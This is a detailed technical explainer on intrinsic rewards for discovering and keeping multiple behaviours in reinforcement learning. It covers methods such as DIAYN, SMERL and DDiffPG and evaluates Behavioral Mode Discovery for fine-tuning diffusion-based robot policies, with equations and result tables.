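A fine-tuned robot can lose a route because nothing in its training rewards it for having more than one. Researchers who train agents without demonstrations faced a related problem earlier, since their agents started with no behaviours and needed a training signal that would lead them to learn several. The usual signal is an intrinsic reward, which is computed from the agent's own behaviour rather than from a task. It can be used before the task reward or alongside it.

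### A reward for being recognisable

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, had an agent draw a label $z$, its mode code, at the start of each episode and keep it until the end. When the episode ends, an inference model $q$ looks at the final state $s$ and guesses which code the agent was following. The agent's reward is

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z),$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that code. With two equally likely codes, the reward is 0 if the model gives the true code a probability of 0.5, 0.59 at 0.9 and $-1.61$ at 0.1. The agent therefore learns to end up in places where its other codes don't lead.

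The average of this reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between codes and states, which is

$$I(Z;S) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\big].$$

The true probability $p(z \mid s)$ is hard to compute, because it depends on how often every code leads to every state. Adding and subtracting $\log q(z \mid s)$ gives

$$I(Z;S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big].$$

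A KL divergence is never negative, so the mutual information is at least as large as the average reward. Training $q$ to guess better shrinks the divergence and tightens the bound, while training the policy makes the codes easier to tell apart. Both steps raise the average reward. With $N$ equally likely codes, the average reward can't exceed $\log N$, which it reaches when every guess is certain and correct.

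Gregor and colleagues tested the method, VIC, on a small grid where random pushes disturbed the agent's movements. After training, its 30 codes led to different parts of the grid. But training failed with neural networks unless they held the reward fixed while the policy learned, and vice versa. The reward also discouraged exploration, because it was low in new places, where the inference model had not yet learned to recognise the code.

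They wrote a second version that treats the agent's individual actions as the choices to infer. In an early test of staged training with this version, the agent first explored a grid of four rooms without a task. They then added a task reward, with a weight of 30, to the intrinsic reward. The agent learned to collect the task reward much faster than one trained on that reward alone. The test measured reward but not how many behaviours the agent still had.

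### DIAYN: equal practice for every code

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, kept the reward and changed how the agent earns it. In their method, DIAYN, the inference model guesses the code from every state, so the agent gets a reward at each step. The policy also earns a bonus for acting randomly. The full objective is

$$I(S;Z) + H(A \mid S) - I(A;Z \mid S) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) + H(A \mid S, Z).$$

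The term $-I(A;Z \mid S)$ discourages the agent from learning skills, indexed by the code $Z$, that differ only in their actions. For example, gripping a cup harder without moving it shouldn't count as a different skill, because an observer can't see the difference. Longhini and colleagues look for modes in states rather than actions for the same reason.

DIAYN also keeps the probability of every code fixed and equal, whereas VIC can learn to draw some codes more often. Codes that are easy to recognise then get more training, which widens the gap between them and the rest. The three-outcome problem has the same feedback, because each outcome's update is multiplied by its probability. When Eysenbach and colleagues let the probabilities of 50 codes change, the effective number of codes in use fell about tenfold.

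Without any task reward, a simulated half-cheetah learned to run forwards, run backwards and do flips. A one-legged hopper learned to hop and dive, and a four-legged ant learned to walk in various curves.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested these skills as starting points for learning a task. For each of the three robots, they took the skill that already earned the most task reward and trained it further on that reward. It learned faster than a randomly initialised policy on all three. The comparison doesn't count the reward-free training, which they assume is free or spread over many tasks. It also discards every other skill, so it doesn't test whether several behaviours would survive training on a task reward.

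In another experiment, a controller chose which skill to run for the next 10 or 100 steps, much as a steering policy chooses noise. Using this controller, the half-cheetah learned to jump hurdles and the ant learned to visit waypoints in order. Methods without skills failed at both tasks. This setup can keep all the skills available, but the controller may still rely on only a few.

### Tiny differences that count as skills

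Mutual information depends on whether a state reveals the code, not on how different the behaviours are. Suppose two codes both send an arm to the left of an obstacle, one of them 5 mm further out. If the inference model can always distinguish them, each receives a reward of $\log 2$, the maximum for two codes, so the agent would gain no further reward by discovering the route on the right.

Small differences are also easier to learn. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022), Park and colleagues point out that an ant can signal its code through the angles of its joints without walking anywhere. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) states the problem formally. For any invertible function $f$,

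$$I(S;Z) = I(f(S);Z),$$

so shrinking every distance by a factor of a thousand leaves the mutual information unchanged.

Eysenbach and colleagues knew of the problem and relied on the randomness bonus to push skills apart. Suppose the positions reached under two codes follow bell curves with standard deviation $\sigma$ and centres a distance $d$ apart. The best possible guess of the code from the position is then right 84% of the time at $d = 2\sigma$ and 99.9% of the time at $d = 6\sigma$. More randomness increases $\sigma$ and so requires a larger separation, but a few standard deviations are enough, and an obstacle may be much wider than that.

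The inference model can also be restricted to features that matter. In the waypoint task, Eysenbach and colleagues gave it only the ant's centre of mass, so that posture no longer counted, and performance improved. This requires deciding in advance which differences are important. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) addresses the related problem of controlling one part of the state without disturbing the rest. It finds that penalising mutual information with the other parts doesn't reliably prevent side effects.

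Park and colleagues' reply is to reward distance. The 2022 method learns a map $\phi$ from states to codes that can't stretch distances,

$$\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(y) \rVert \le \lVert x - y \rVert,$$

and rewards movement in the direction that the code specifies. A large movement on the map then requires a large movement in the world. The 2023 paper objects that plain distance can still favour simple behaviours, and measures it by how hard a change is for the agent to bring about. *METRA* (2023) uses the number of steps needed to get from one state to another.

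These methods suit agents that should learn to travel. At least in the 2022 version, they are less suited to separating two routes to the same target, because the rewards over an episode add up, apart from discounting, to the total displacement on the map. That total is the same whether the arm passed on the left or the right.

### SMERL: paying for variety only near the best return

Skills learned without a task may be no use for one. Some of the half-cheetah's consisted of falling over. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, therefore abandon the strict order of stages and use both rewards in one training run. Their method, SMERL, gives the agent

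$$r_{\text{SMERL}} = r + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}\{R(\pi_z) \ge R^* - \varepsilon\}\,\big(\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\big).$$

Here $R(\pi_z)$ is the return under code $z$, and $R^*$ is the best return, estimated by first training an ordinary agent with SAC. The policy $\pi_z$ earns the bonus for variety only if its return is within $\varepsilon$ of $R^*$. The main experiments used five codes, with $\alpha$ set to 10 and $\varepsilon$ to 10% of the ordinary agent's return.

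Without the bonus, different codes can end up producing the same behaviour, even when each is trained equally often. In a navigation test with six codes, a policy trained on the task reward alone took the straight line to the goal under nearly all of them. With SMERL, which includes the bonus, the six codes produced distinct paths.

Kumar and colleagues' justification incorrectly states that the information a trajectory carries about the code is at least the sum of the information its states carry, $I(\tau;z) \ge \sum_t I(s_t;z)$. If each of 100 states reveals which of two equally likely codes is in use, the sum is $100 \log 2$, but the whole trajectory can carry at most $\log 2$. The average over states is a valid lower bound. For episodes of fixed length, it differs from the sum only by a constant factor, which $\alpha$ can absorb, so the error doesn't affect the method.

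Kumar and colleagues then disturbed three simulated robots with obstacles, sudden forces and motor failures. They ran each of the five codes once and kept the one with the highest return. In every type of test, SMERL was at least as robust as SAC with either one code or five. In one run with the half-cheetah, the code that did best without a disturbance scored $-424$ under a moderate force, while another scored $-223$. Adding the two rewards was less consistent than SMERL overall, but did better when a two-legged walker's motors failed.

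The threshold determines when the agent earns the bonus and doesn't guarantee a good return under every code. In the same half-cheetah run, returns without a disturbance ranged from $-72$ to $-133$ across codes. Results also depended on the choice of $\varepsilon$, and no method was robust to the largest disturbances.

SMERL in effect reverses the staged order, because each code has to do the task well before it receives a bonus for variety. That could be a handicap when a gap separates the solutions. An arm that has learned to pass an obstacle on the left will start hitting it if the arm's path shifts gradually to the right. Its return then drops below the threshold, the bonus disappears and the task reward pushes it back to the left. The navigation test had no obstacle between its paths, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

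### DDiffPG: a value function for each mode

The methods above fix the number of codes in advance. *Learning Multimodal Behaviors from Scratch with Diffusion Policy Gradient* introduces DDiffPG, which instead finds the modes during training and gives each its own value function. DDiffPG trains a diffusion policy without demonstrations, but it does need a task because it looks for modes among successful attempts.

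To find successes in the first place, the agent receives an intrinsic reward for moving from familiar states to unfamiliar ones:

$$r_{\text{intr}} = \max\big(\text{novelty}(s') - \alpha\,\text{novelty}(s),\ 0\big).$$

The novelty of a state is the error one network makes when it predicts the output of a second network, which is random and fixed. The error is large in states the agent has rarely visited.

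Li and colleagues then compare the successful trajectories using dynamic time warping, which aligns two trajectories even if they differ in length or speed. Each trajectory starts in its own group, and they merge the closest groups until the remaining ones are further apart than a set threshold. Each remaining group counts as a mode. They assign each failed trajectory to the group whose successful trajectories it most resembles. They repeat the grouping regularly, and each new group inherits the value function of the old group it overlaps most.

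For mode $i$, the value function $Q_i$ learns only from that mode's trajectories. It improves the stored actions by small steps uphill,

$$a_{\text{target}} \leftarrow a_{\text{target}} + \eta\,\nabla_a Q_i(s, a_{\text{target}}),$$

and the diffusion policy learns to imitate the improved actions. Every training batch combines samples from all the modes. A separate value function handles exploration, so the agent keeps looking for new solutions after it has mastered some.

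Li and colleagues tested DDiffPG in four mazes with a simulated ant and on four robot arm tasks. The table compares it with DIPO, which also trains diffusion policies on reward but does not use separate modes. The mode counts come from 20 episodes.

| Task | Possible modes | Modes used by DDiffPG | Modes used by DIPO | Steps with DDiffPG | Steps with DIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 75.7 | 75.3 |
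| Ant maze 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 66.8 | 34.6 |
| Ant maze 3 | 5 | 4.3 | 1 | 142.5 | 99.3 |
| Ant maze 4 | 4 | 3.8 | 1 | 151.1 | 86.9 |
| Reach | 4 | 2.8 | 1 | 23.8 | 18.6 |
| Peg in hole | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Close a drawer | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 23.6 | 22.8 |
| Open a cabinet | 2 | 2 | 1 | 21.1 | 19.6 |

DDiffPG succeeded in at least 98% of episodes on every task. DIPO did too, except in the second maze, where it reached 75%. Some of the extra modes are longer routes, which take more time to complete. Training was also about five times slower than with SAC. The two modes counted in the first maze may not be two behaviours from the same start, because the ant's starting position varies and the policy learned to take whichever route was shorter.

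DIPO also trained a diffusion policy and received the same novelty reward, but it still ended with one mode on all eight tasks, so an expressive policy and a reward for exploration are not enough to prevent collapse. Li and colleagues credit the separate value functions and the mixed batches, but they never removed either one, so their experiments can't show how much each contributed.

The separate value functions and the batches could both plausibly help. A single value function can push actions towards the shorter route, whereas $Q_i$ compares an action on the long route only with other actions on that route. The batches address the feedback in the three-outcome problem, because a mode's share of the training data no longer depends on how often the policy uses it. Li and colleagues suggest that the method could also fine-tune an existing policy without destroying its modes, but they didn't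 test this.

### ExDM: broad exploration, then a task

Ying, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, return to separate stages. In their method, ExDM, a diffusion model learns the distribution of all the states the agent has visited. The intrinsic reward is that model's error in predicting added noise,

$$R_{\text{score}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon, t}\big[\lVert \varepsilon_{\theta'}(s_t \mid t) - \varepsilon \rVert^2\big],$$

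where $s_t$ is the state after adding noise $\varepsilon$ at level $t$. As with DDiffPG's novelty measure, the error tends to be large in unfamiliar states. A simple Gaussian policy does the exploring, because drawing actions from a diffusion policy is slow. Meanwhile a diffusion policy $\pi_d$ learns to imitate everything the explorer did.

Ying and colleagues measured how much of each of seven mazes different methods visited in 100,000 steps without a task reward. ExDM covered 71% to 99%, depending on the maze, while DIAYN covered 29% to 44%. Park and colleagues' 2022 distance-based method did no better than DIAYN overall, at 28% to 45%. The state in these mazes is just a position, so they don't test whether the distance reward stops a method from exploiting joint angles, as it was meant to.

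High coverage doesn't show that a policy has learned several behaviours. The figures include every place visited during training, while the exploring policy kept changing. A policy could visit most of a maze over 100,000 steps and still end up with only one way of reaching any given place. ExDM also has no mode codes, so a user can't ask for a particular behaviour.

For the second stage, Ying and colleagues add the task reward and a KL penalty that keeps the diffusion policy close to $\pi_d$. Each update aims for

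$$\pi_n(a \mid s) \propto \pi_d(a \mid s)\, e^{Q_{n-1}(s,a)/\beta},$$

which is the penalised optimum $G_\beta$ applied to one state at a time, with the estimated value $Q_{n-1}$ in place of the reward, so equally valuable actions keep their earlier proportions.

They trained policies for 2 million steps without reward, then fine-tuned them for 100,000 steps with the task reward, on 16 tasks across four simulated robots. The fine-tuned diffusion policy achieved higher returns than diffusion policies trained with four other methods. In a separate comparison, the Gaussian policy outperformed earlier methods of reward-free pretraining.

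In these main experiments, Ying and colleagues evaluate fine-tuning only by return and measure variety only before the task reward is introduced, so the results can't show whether several ways of doing a task survived. The Gaussian policy also scored higher than the diffusion policy, which they suspect had too little training. A Gaussian policy's action distribution has a single peak in each state, so the higher-scoring policy is less able to keep both left and right as options where the routes divide.

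## Behavioral Mode Discovery: first find the modes, then add the task reward

A policy trained on varied demonstrations already contains several behaviours, so it doesn't have to discover them from scratch, as DIAYN's agents did. But the behaviours have no labels, and because the noise changes with every chunk of actions, no single noise value corresponds to a behaviour such as "left". Behavioral Mode Discovery (BMD), by Longhini and colleagues, first trains a small network to call up each behaviour by a code, without any task reward. It then adds the task reward, while still giving a bonus when different codes produce recognisably different behaviours.

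### A steering policy with a mode code

BMD uses three networks. The pretrained diffusion policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, w)$ turns a state and a noise sample into a chunk of four actions. A steering policy $\pi_\psi(w \mid s, z)$ chooses the noise, as in DSRL, but it also receives a mode code $z$ that stays the same for the whole episode. An inference model $q_\phi(z \mid s)$ estimates the code from the states that the robot reaches. With the diffusion policy frozen, each code has its own distribution over actions:

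$$\pi(a \mid s, z) = \int \pi_\theta(a \mid s, w)\, \pi_\psi(w \mid s, z)\, dw.$$

The code removes a limitation of ordinary steering, which usually draws its noise from a single bell curve. In the earlier robot example, noise below $-0.52$ leads left and noise above $0.84$ leads right. A single curve that covers both ranges also covers the values between them, which cause collisions. With two codes, the curve can be centred at $-1.5$ under one code and at $1.8$ under the other. If both curves have a standard deviation of 0.3, each code succeeds in at least 99.9% of attempts, and drawing the codes equally often splits the attempts evenly between the two routes.

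Having codes makes this possible but doesn't ensure it. In SMERL's navigation test, nearly all codes led to the same path when the task reward was the only signal. Longhini and colleagues therefore add the bonus from DIAYN:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{env}}(s, a) + \lambda\,\big(\log q_\phi(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\big).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the bonus counts relative to the task reward $r_{\text{env}}$. As in DIAYN, the average bonus is a lower bound on the mutual information between codes and states.

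With four equally likely codes, $p(z) = 1/4$ and the bonus before weighting is $\log(4q)$, where $q$ is the probability the inference model gives to the true code. The bonus is 1.386 when $q = 1$, about 1.28 when $q = 0.9$, and zero when the model gives all four codes equal probability. When $q = 0.05$, it is $-1.61$.

The term $\log p(z)$ is constant, but it affects whether an agent benefits from prolonging an episode. Eysenbach and colleagues include it because the bonus would otherwise never be positive, and an agent could do best by ending the episode as soon as possible. Including it can have the opposite effect when an episode ends on success, because a robot with a recognisable code collects more bonus by taking longer. Eysenbach and colleagues note that the term can be removed for tasks that an agent should finish quickly, but Longhini and colleagues keep it.

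### The training schedule

In each epoch, the algorithm collects a batch of episodes and then updates the networks:

1. It draws a code at random, with equal probabilities, and holds it fixed for the episode.
2. At each decision, the steering policy chooses noise, the diffusion policy turns the noise into actions and the robot carries them out.
3. The inference model assigns a probability to the true code in the new state, which determines the bonus.
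4. After the batch, PPO updates the steering policy and a value estimate $V(s, z)$. The inference model learns to predict the codes by minimising $-\log q_\phi(z \mid s)$.

For the first 200 epochs the robot earns only the bonus. After that it earns the task reward as well.

This loop counteracts the feedback in the three-outcome problem, where the more common success received larger updates, in two ways. Every code gets the same share of episodes, however well it does. The value estimate also depends on the code, so training compares an attempt on a long route with what that code normally achieves, not with attempts on a shorter route under another code.

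Episodes start short and stay the same length for the first 100 epochs. They then grow by a fixed step every 20 epochs until they reach full length, which leaves time for about five increases before the task reward is added. Longhini and colleagues do this because the steering policy must simultaneously learn to follow one behaviour consistently through an episode and to make that behaviour recognisable. Short episodes let it first learn to be consistent over a few steps. The approach suits tasks such as four-goal navigation, where the routes diverge immediately. In Avoid, many routes diverge late, so short episodes may contain little of the variety that the codes should capture.

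Longhini and colleagues also add random noise to the inference model's inputs during training, so that it can't rely on tiny differences between states. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.0, 0.01 or 0.001, depending on the task. Suppose the state is a position in metres, and consider the earlier pair of codes that both pass on the left, 5 mm apart. With training noise of 0.01, or 10 mm, the best inference model gives the true code a probability of 0.53, and the bonus for two codes is 0.06 out of a possible 0.69. With noise of 1 mm, the model can separate the two paths almost perfectly, and both codes get nearly the full bonus. The right amount of noise therefore depends on how far apart the real modes are, which designers may not know in advance.

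The published descriptions differ on what the inference model receives. The main text and implementation notes give it only the state, while parts of the algorithm also give it the action. If the action were included, codes could receive a bonus for differences between actions that never affect the robot's path. Longhini and colleagues looked at states to avoid this.

### Why the task reward comes later

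An untrained inference model gives each of four codes a probability of about 0.25, so the bonus is close to zero whatever the robot does. If the task reward were present from the start, the bonus would not counteract it, and the reward could train all the codes towards the same route. The states would then contain no information about the code, so even a well-trained inference model could do no better than chance, and the bonus would stay at zero.

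The same problem can arise without a task reward. *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022) describes a "dead loop" early in training, in which the policy behaves so similarly under different codes that the classifier cannot tell the codes apart, and the policy therefore gets no signal to vary its behaviour. BMD should escape this loop more easily than methods that start from scratch, because the pretrained policy already takes different routes for different noise values. If the noise chosen under two codes differs even slightly, the robot can end up in clearly different places.

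The first stage doesn't distinguish success from failure. In the robot example, hitting the obstacle is as recognisable as passing it on the left, so one code may end up producing collisions. The second stage adds the task reward and has to move that code to a successful route without merging the codes that already succeed.

### How much task reward outweighs the bonus

Merging two modes reduces the bonus, but it can still happen. The threshold was calculated for this reference and is not a result from the paper.

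Suppose four codes lead to four separate modes and the inference model recognises each one perfectly, so the mean bonus is $\log 4 = 1.386$. One code then moves into another's mode. After the inference model has adapted, it can give each of the two codes in the shared mode a probability of only 0.5, so their bonuses fall to $\log 2 = 0.693$. The new mean is

$$\frac{2 \times 1.386 + 2 \times 0.693}{4} = 1.040.$$

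The mean bonus has fallen by 0.347. Only one code in four gains task reward from the move, so a gain of $\Delta$ per step raises the mean task reward by $\Delta/4$. At equilibrium, the move therefore pays when $\Delta/4 > 0.347\lambda$, or

$$\Delta > 1.39\lambda.$$

The exact threshold is $2\lambda\log 2$ and is the same for any number of codes. A third code needs a gain of $1.91\lambda$ to leave its own mode and join the same pair, and a fourth needs $2.25\lambda$. A moderate difference in reward could therefore merge some modes and leave others intact.

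The calculation so far compares only the start and the end of the move. During training, a code may send a growing share $x$ of its episodes into the other mode. An up-to-date inference model gives the code a probability of $q = x/(1+x)$ there, and each further episode that switches loses $-\lambda\log q$ of bonus per step:

| Share of the code's episodes in the other mode | Probability of the code there | Bonus lost per step when one more episode switches |
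|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | $4.62\lambda$ |
| 10% | 0.09 | $2.40\lambda$ |
| 33% | 0.25 | $1.39\lambda$ |
| 100% | 0.50 | $0.69\lambda$ |

The first episodes to switch lose the most, so gradual training may keep separate modes apart even when merging them would increase the total reward. The incentive to separate codes that already share a mode is much weaker. With a gain of $1.2\lambda$, codes that start in separate modes stay there, but codes that start in the same mode don't separate, because doing so would recover only $0.69\lambda$. This is a second reason to separate the codes before adding the task reward.

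Spare codes also change how well each mode is protected. If two modes have two codes each, the first code to switch needs a gain of only $0.52\lambda$, but the next one, which would leave its old mode empty, needs $2.25\lambda$. In most tasks, Longhini and colleagues use somewhat more codes than they expect to need, up to 64 in Franka Kitchen.

The threshold also limits how large $\lambda$ can be. Suppose episodes last 50 steps and end with a reward of 1 for the short route, 0.9 for the long route and 0 for a collision. Ignoring discounting, merging two codes increases the objective when the reward gained per episode exceeds $50 \times 1.39\lambda$, or about $69\lambda$. The long route is kept only if $69\lambda$ is more than 0.1, so $\lambda$ must be above 0.0014. A code will move from collisions to a route that another code already uses only if $69\lambda$ is less than 1, so $\lambda$ must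 be below 0.014. These figures assume that the inference model can recognise the code at every step. If the routes separate only halfway through, the bonus protects them for half as many steps and both limits double.

Longhini and colleagues acknowledge that $\lambda$ needs careful tuning, because too much weight on the bonus slowed learning and reduced success.

### Attaching BMD to the three kinds of fine-tuning

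BMD replaces DSRL's steering policy with the coded version and keeps the diffusion policy frozen throughout, so like DSRL it can't add new behaviours. *LoRN* (2026), a paper on steering large robot models, notes that more variation in a robot's actions doesn't necessarily bring more success, so distinct codes can correspond to different ways of failing.

The bonus can also reward unusual noise. Simsir and Oguz limit how far steering moves the noise from its original distribution, because a diffusion policy can behave erratically when it receives noise that was rare in pretraining. Erratic behaviour may be easy to recognise, so the bonus could be high for a code that produces it. In discussing their results, Longhini and colleagues mention a penalty for departing from the normal noise distribution, but neither their reward formula nor their algorithm explicitly includes one.

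For residual correction, the steering policy chooses the noise for the frozen diffusion policy, and the correction network adjusts the resulting actions. Unlike the correction network in Policy Decorator, this one trains on the total reward, so the bonus falls if its corrections gradually push a left-hand route to the right.

In direct fine-tuning, the steering policy supplies the starting noise while DPPO retrains the denoising network. The starting noise must still influence the action; otherwise the codes have no effect. Longhini and colleagues therefore combine BMD only with the two-step version of DPPO.

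In the residual and direct versions, the coded steering policy guides exploration, and the inference model checks that the behaviours still match the modes found earlier. But as fine-tuning improves the robot, it reaches states that the inference model was not trained on. The bonus is low in those states, as it was in new places under VIC, so it can discourage the robot from changing its behaviour even when the modes would stay distinct.

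Longhini and colleagues found it best to keep training the inference model, but at a very low learning rate. The model can then adapt to new states without quickly forgetting which code belongs to which mode. However, they report that training was less stable because the model had to track the robot's changing states.

Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, instead train several inference models and reward the agent where they disagree:

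$$r_{\text{extra}} = H\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} q_i(z \mid s)\Big] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H\big[q_i(z \mid s)\big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $M$ the number of models. If one of two models gives two codes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, the extra reward is 0.37. If both give 0.5 and 0.5 after plenty of training, it is zero, because the codes really do overlap there. This helped agents learn more skills in a grid of four rooms and across 57 Atari games. BMD doesn't include it.

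After training, an engineer can keep the steering policy and choose a behaviour by its code, or remove it and draw ordinary random noise again. In the steering version, as with DSRL, removing the steering policy undoes all the fine-tuning, but in the other two versions the corrections or the retrained network remain.

### Mutual information as a measure of modes

Longhini and colleagues also propose mutual information as a measure of how multimodal a policy is. They prove that if two noise values lead to different action distributions in some state, the mutual information between noise and action, $I(W; A \mid S)$, is positive. The proof assumes that the variables are discrete and that both noise values and the state have positive probability. $I(W; A \mid S)$ is the average divergence between the action distribution for each noise value and the overall action distribution. The overall distribution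 can't equal two different distributions, so at least one divergence is positive.

Positive mutual information doesn't imply several modes, so it isn't enough to measure multimodality. For example, the policy $a = \mu(s) + \sigma w$ has positive mutual information because the action depends on the noise $w$, but its actions follow a single bell curve, which has only one mode.

A larger value doesn't mean there are more modes either. When the noise determines the action, as it does in a steered policy, and the actions fall into discrete ranges, $I(W; A \mid S)$ equals the entropy of the actions. One broad mode spread evenly over eight ranges gives a value of $\log 8 = 2.08$, while two equally likely narrow modes that occupy one range each give $\log 2 = 0.69$.

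Longhini and colleagues partly address this by replacing actions with states and noise with codes. They estimate $I(Z; S)$ after training the steering policy to maximise it. This reflects how many distinguishable behaviours steering can produce, not how often the policy produces them without steering. Unlike the entropy of mode use, it could be as high for a policy that goes right in only 2% of its attempts as for one that goes right in half of them, because a code can select the right-hand route every time.

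They tested the estimate on the four-goal navigation task. They trained three policies, each on demonstrations with a different number of goals (one, two or four). For each policy, they then trained an inference model and a steering policy with four codes, and computed the estimate from 1,024 trajectories. Strouse and colleagues show how to convert such an estimate into an effective number of behaviours by taking the exponential of the mean bonus.

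| Goals in the demonstrations | Ideal mutual information | Estimate | Effective number of behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 1.06 | 2.9 |

The estimate puts the three policies in the right order. The one-goal result is the most useful, because the theory allows a single broad mode to have positive mutual information. Small random variations in the one-goal demonstrations didn't raise the estimate, possibly because of the noise added to the inference model's inputs. An estimate of zero could also mean that training never escaped the dead loop, but that is less likely here because the same procedure worked with two and four goals.

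The result for four goals is harder to interpret, because an estimate of 1.06 could mean either three clear modes or four that are harder to recognise. If two of the four codes shared a mode and the inference model recognised everything else perfectly, the value would be 1.04. Longhini and colleagues' plots support four modes, because each code produces its own distinct set of trajectories. All of these trajectories start at the centre, where no model could identify the code, and those early states lower the average.

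Longhini and colleagues also report that the inference model's loss fell from 1.38 with one goal to 0.82 with two and 0.33 with four. With four equally likely codes, the estimate is $\log 4$ minus the loss, so the losses aren't independent support for it.

The test covers only a point moving on a plane, with four goals in clearly different directions. A robot arm can move in many more slightly different ways, and these small differences could reveal the code and so raise the estimate without adding a mode. Longhini and colleagues occasionally saw two codes lead to the same mode. They attribute this to the fact that the estimate does not depend on how far apart behaviours are, a property described in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*.

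## What Behavioral Mode Discovery kept, and what each part contributed

Longhini and colleagues added BMD to residual correction, steering and the two-step version of DPPO and tested the combinations on the same simulated tasks as the ordinary methods. BMD raised the number of modes covered in 11 of 17 comparisons. In four of the other six, the ordinary method already kept every mode.

The table shows the average number of modes covered without and with BMD, followed by the success rate with BMD in brackets. "Direct" means two-step DPPO.

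| Task | Known modes | Residual | Steering | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 22.5° | 4 | 4.00 → 4.00 (100%) | 1.00 → 1.33 (33%) | 2.33 → 4.00 (100%) |
| Navigation, 45° | 4 | 2.00 → 4.00 (100%) | 0.33 → 0.33 (33%) | 1.67 → 3.00 (100%) |
| Reach | 2 | 2.00 → 2.00 (99%) | 2.00 → 2.00 (100%) | 2.00 → 2.00 (98%) |
| Lift | 2 | 1.00 → 2.00 (99%) | 0.67 → 1.67 (88%) | 1.00 → 1.00 (99%) |
| Avoid | 24 | 1.00 → 7.33 (99%) | 2.00 → 10.00 (100%) | 6.33 → 9.67 (94%) |
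| ANYmal walking | 4 | – | 1.00 → 3.67 (97%) | – |
| Franka Kitchen | 24 | – | 1.00 → 2.33 (82%) | – |

### Uneven gains

BMD had both its best and worst results on Lift. Residual correction alone perfected one grip and lost the other, but with BMD it used both equally often and succeeded in 99% of episodes. Direct fine-tuning kept only one grip with or without BMD, and its entropy barely changed, from 0.05 to 0.06.

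One possible reason is that DPPO retrains the diffusion network and can change it until every starting noise leads to the same grip, so the codes have no effect. Steering can't do this because it keeps the network frozen, and residual correction can make only limited changes to each action. But direct fine-tuning with BMD did well in navigation, so the problem doesn't arise in every task.

On Avoid, BMD kept between 7 and 10 routes on average, compared with 20 before fine-tuning. Entropy fell proportionally less, from 0.63 to between 0.53 and 0.58, which is equivalent to going from about seven equally used routes to five or six. Many of the lost routes were therefore probably ones the pretrained policy seldom took. The number of codes may also have limited coverage. The implementation notes list 4, 8 and 16 codes, and if each code follows one route, even 16 can't cover 24 routes.

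Steering did badly in navigation even with BMD. With the goals rotated by 22.5 degrees, ordinary steering had always reached a goal, but only ever one of the four. With BMD, the averages and standard deviations imply that one training run reached all four goals and the other two reached none. The successful run shows that the frozen diffusion network could already produce all four routes, so the problem at this rotation was unreliable training of the steering policy. Longhini and colleagues conclude instead that the diffusion network itself needs further training in this task.

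At 45 degrees, steering covered no more goals with BMD than without it. At least one published figure for this case must be wrong. With mode-averaged success at 8%, overall success could reach the reported 33% only if nearly all episodes in the successful runs went to one goal, but the reported entropy of 0.84 is too high for that.

On ANYmal, steering with BMD kept all four goals in two runs and three in the third. Residual correction achieved the same coverage without BMD, so limiting the size of the corrections was enough for this task. It wasn't enough on Lift or Avoid, where residual correction alone kept only one mode.

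In Franka Kitchen, BMD raised coverage from 1 to 2.33 of 24 orders, but success fell from 99% to 82%. Besides the one order that the ordinary methods left, the robot completed microwave, then kettle, then burner, and in some runs microwave, then burner, then light switch. Longhini and colleagues attribute the lower success to some orders being less reliable than others. A user who only needs three subtasks finished would do better with ordinary steering, unless one of the codes proved equally reliable.

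### Exploration bonuses on ANYmal

To test whether a general incentive to explore would also keep several modes, Longhini and colleagues gave the steering policy on ANYmal one of two other bonuses. One rewarded randomness, measured by entropy. The other rewarded novelty, measured by the same kind of prediction error that DDiffPG uses, which shrinks as states become familiar. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced this novelty bonus in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*.

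Neither bonus helped. The robot reached a goal in every episode, but always the same one, just as it had without a bonus.

A novelty bonus compares each state with everything the robot has seen in training. Once the robot has visited all four goals often enough, none of them is novel, and the bonus no longer rewards it for using more than one. Burda and colleagues observed a similar effect in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent trained on the bonus alone found more than half of the rooms, but it had no incentive to keep interacting with objects once the interactions became repetitive. BMD's bonus doesn't fade this way because it depends on how the current behaviours under different codes compare with each other.

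The entropy bonus probably failed because, as with SAC's bonus for randomness, varied noise can still lead to a single goal.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of BMD's bonus, because BMD also gives the steering policy a mode code, which neither of the other bonuses requires. Without a code, the policy draws its noise from a single bell curve and may be unable to represent several goals well, whatever the bonus. Testing a steering policy with codes but no bonus, or with codes and the novelty bonus, would separate the two effects. The closest evidence is from Kumar and colleagues, who found that nearly all codes produced the same path when the task reward was the only signal. But their agent learned from scratch, and codes might behave differently when a pretrained policy already contains several routes.

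### How much the discovery stage added

Longhini and colleagues tested the staged schedule itself on Lift with residual correction, by removing one part of BMD at a time:

| Version | Mode-averaged success | Grips covered | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual correction without BMD | 50% | 1.00 of 2 | 0.00 |
| Full BMD | 99% | 2.00 of 2 | 1.00 |
| No discovery stage | 79% | 1.33 of 2 | 0.74 |
| Full-length episodes from the start | 83% | 1.33 of 2 | 0.95 |
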